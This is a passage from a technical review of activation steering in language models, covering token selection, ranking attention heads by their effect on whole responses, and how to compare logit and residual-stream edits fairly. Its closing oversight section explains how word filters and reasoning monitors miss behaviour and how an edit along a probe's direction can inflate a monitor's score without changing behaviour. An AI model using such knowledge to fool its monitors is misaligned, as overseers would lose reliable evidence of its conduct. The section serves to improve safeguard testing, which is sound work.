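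When only the smallest shares of tokens were steered, both new methods changed the behaviour two to three times as much as random selection did. They also preserved fluency better. When Gemma 2 2B followed ordinary instructions, its perplexity was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 with toxicity steering at every token. Steering half the tokens gave a perplexity of 30.2 with random selection and about 24 with either new method. Holding the strength fixed made the methods easier to compare, but it may have put random selection at a disadvantage, since sparse steering works best at higher strengths.

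When only a small share of tokens received a residual-stream edit, the least effective rules chose tokens where the model was uncertain about the next word. Hu and colleagues, however, got their best results by editing logits at uncertain positions. These findings are compatible because when the next token is nearly certain, only a residual-stream edit can still have an effect, through the cache. A schedule that works well for one kind of edit may therefore work poorly for the other.

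Here the projection is useful as a readout for deciding when to steer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) similarly uses a classifier's decision boundary to choose which tokens to steer.

### Choosing components by their effect on whole answers

To decide where in the model to intervene, researchers often measure which component most changes the logit of one telltale token. This works poorly for a property like verse, which no single token defines. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, scored attention heads by their effect on whole responses instead. Their method has four steps:

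1. Write two prompts that differ only in the property, such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?", and save the model's response to each.
2. Run the prose prompt, but replace one head's output with its output from the verse prompt.
3. Compute how probable each saved response is in this patched run.
4. Rank all heads by the average score over many such pairs, and steer the highest-ranked ones.

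The score for a head is

score = log P(verse response | prose prompt, patched head) − log P(prose response | prose prompt, patched head)

Each term is a sum over all tokens of a response, so a head can rank highly without having a large effect on the first word.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested steering for refusal, writing in verse and reducing flattery in three models of about 11 to 14 billion parameters. A response succeeded only if a judge gave it top marks for the target property, relevance and fluency. Averaged over many steering strengths and numbers of heads, the success rate was 40 per cent with their ranking, 34 per cent with heads chosen by linear probes and 27 per cent with random heads. The advantage was largest for difference-of-means vectors. When they instead overwrote heads with average activations, probes chose better heads for verse in two of the three models.

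Choosing heads carefully may also be unnecessary. In the Qwen model, steering every head at the lowest strength succeeded in 94–100 per cent of cases on all three tasks. These tests used the prompts that had supplied the vectors. On new datasets, success fell to 10–30 per cent for flattery, 40–80 per cent for refusals and 20–80 per cent for verse.

Zhang and colleagues also chose components by their causal effect, setting each one's contribution to zero and measuring the change in the model's preference for the desired response. This method beat three random selections in all four model-task combinations in their main comparison, but probes did better in one. In Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' experiment, ranking heads by the effect of setting them to zero was the least successful ranking method, slightly worse than random choice. A causal ranking is therefore a good starting point, but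 anyone using it still has to compare it with random components on new prompts.

The difference between two logits may miss part of a vector's effect, so *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) checks single-token scores by measuring whether a patch moves the entire next-token distribution towards that of the steered run. This check takes less compute, but it still covers only one step of the text.

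### A fair comparison of output and residual-stream edits

Few studies compare the two kinds of edit under equal conditions. Eshraghi and colleagues declined to compare the results in their random-steering paper directly with those of Hu and colleagues, because the training, generation and evaluation all differed. A fair comparison would give both edits the same goal, prompts and judge, let the model write complete answers, and tune both edits on separate prompts with similar effort. It should test a context-dependent output edit as well as a static one, since a static edit is a weak baseline for most targets.

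*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one suitable method to test. The method adds a different vector after the last layer at each position of the answer, which amounts to editing the logits, and tunes these vectors for each prompt by sampling answers and scoring them. The answers it found scored highest on average in six of seven combinations of model and task. It needs a way to score answers and many samples per prompt, so a fair test would have to account for both.

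The comparison also has to match how far each edit moves the model from its normal behaviour. The length of a steering vector and the size of a logit bias aren't comparable units. Even two biases of the same size can have very different effects. For a small bias b on a token with probability p, the KL divergence at that step is about

½ · b² · p · (1 − p)

Changing one token's logit by b = 0.2 gives a divergence of about 0.005 if the token's probability is 0.5, and about 0.00002 if it is 0.001. Entesari and colleagues derive the general case, where the divergence is about half the variance of the logit changes under the model's own probabilities.

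A better common measure is the divergence over the whole text. If P is the unedited model and Q the edited one, then

D = sum over steps t of the average of KL( Q(next token | text so far) ‖ P(next token | text so far) )

where the average runs over texts that the edited model writes. To estimate D, let the edited model write an answer, run the same text through the unedited model with a clean cache, and add up the differences at each token. This works for both kinds of edit. D tends to grow with length, so the answers should also be similarly long.

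Some of this divergence is unavoidable. If the unedited model reaches the target with probability p, an edit that makes the target certain must have a D of at least ln(1/p), which was 1.77 in the shipwreck example. The rest comes from changes the target didn't require. Plotting success against D at several strengths would show which edit achieves the same success with less divergence. Zhang and colleagues made this type of comparison for positive film reviews. Their edit matched the score of a model trained on preferences, with a divergence of about 0.017 per token compared with 0.018 for that model.

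Both edits need controls at the same D. A residual-stream edit needs to be compared with an edit along a random direction and, ideally, also with one along a meaningful direction for an unrelated property. For a logit edit, the control is the same biases shuffled among the tokens.

Finally, the comparison should include a run with the text held fixed, to separate the effect of the cache from that of the words. As in Berg and Kaiser's experiment, the model could continue the same steered text with the edit switched off, once with the edited cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the text. If the target behaviour continued equally often in both, the words would be enough to sustain it. The same test would answer the question that Zhu and Zhu left open. A logit edit doesn't need this test, because its cache already matches the text.

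### Consequences for oversight

People who oversee AI systems often rely on filters that block certain words or phrases, but the behaviour may continue without them. Models kept checking their work after a ban on "Wait", and most failures to redirect a model's reasoning on harmful requests occurred because the model expressed its intention in words that the detector missed. A test of a filter therefore has to measure the behaviour, for instance whether the model completes the harmful task.

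Normal-looking text is also weak evidence that an intervention had no effect. When He and colleagues suppressed 25 reasoning features in Qwen3-4B and asked it to reason step by step, accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 61.1 to 12.1 per cent. The answers were no shorter, averaging 479 tokens compared with 421 before the suppression. A monitor that checked only whether the model had written out its reasoning would have missed the drop in accuracy.

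A shift in one token's logit is easy to overinterpret. Han and colleagues could usually change the next candidate a model named, but its final answer almost never changed. In RealControlBench, a better first decision about a tool didn't ensure a correct call later. Anyone who uses a logit to judge whether a safeguard works should also run the model through the whole task many times.

A model can behave well even when some of its layers push it away from the desired answer. Zhang and colleagues removed the contribution of each attention layer in Llama-3-8B on 300 questions. In 283 of them, at least one layer clearly pushed the model towards the desired answer and at least one clearly pushed it away. Training on preferences changed these effects considerably, but 11 of the 32 layers still pushed away from the desired answer on average. This also happens when the model answers correctly, so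 it isn't a sign of a hidden goal. But better answers after training don't prove that the training removed whatever had worked against them.

Probes and other internal monitors avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on the model's wording. A monitor used to raise an alarm only has to predict the behaviour reliably, including on new kinds of input and when someone tries to evade it, but one used to explain why the model acts as it does, or to guide an edit, also needs a causal test. In RealControlBench, steering along the direction of a probe trained to separate safe from unsafe actions improved the models' own judgements by at most 0.2 percentage points. Steering along a direction computed from differences between pairs of examples improved them by 11 to 17 points, though accuracy still didn't exceed about 51 per cent.

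A causal test would edit the monitored direction, compare the effect on behaviour with that of an unrelated direction, and repeat the edit with the text held fixed. The unrelated direction that Esakkiraja and colleagues used, which changed no tool calls, is a good example of this control. The test must not use the monitor's own score as its measure of success. If the monitor computes w·h and someone adds αv to the residual stream at the layer it reads, the new score is

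w·(h + αv) = w·h + α·(w·v)

The edit changes the score by α·(w·v) whether or not the model's behaviour changes. A reassuring score may therefore reflect only the edit, so the evidence has to come from the model's behaviour.
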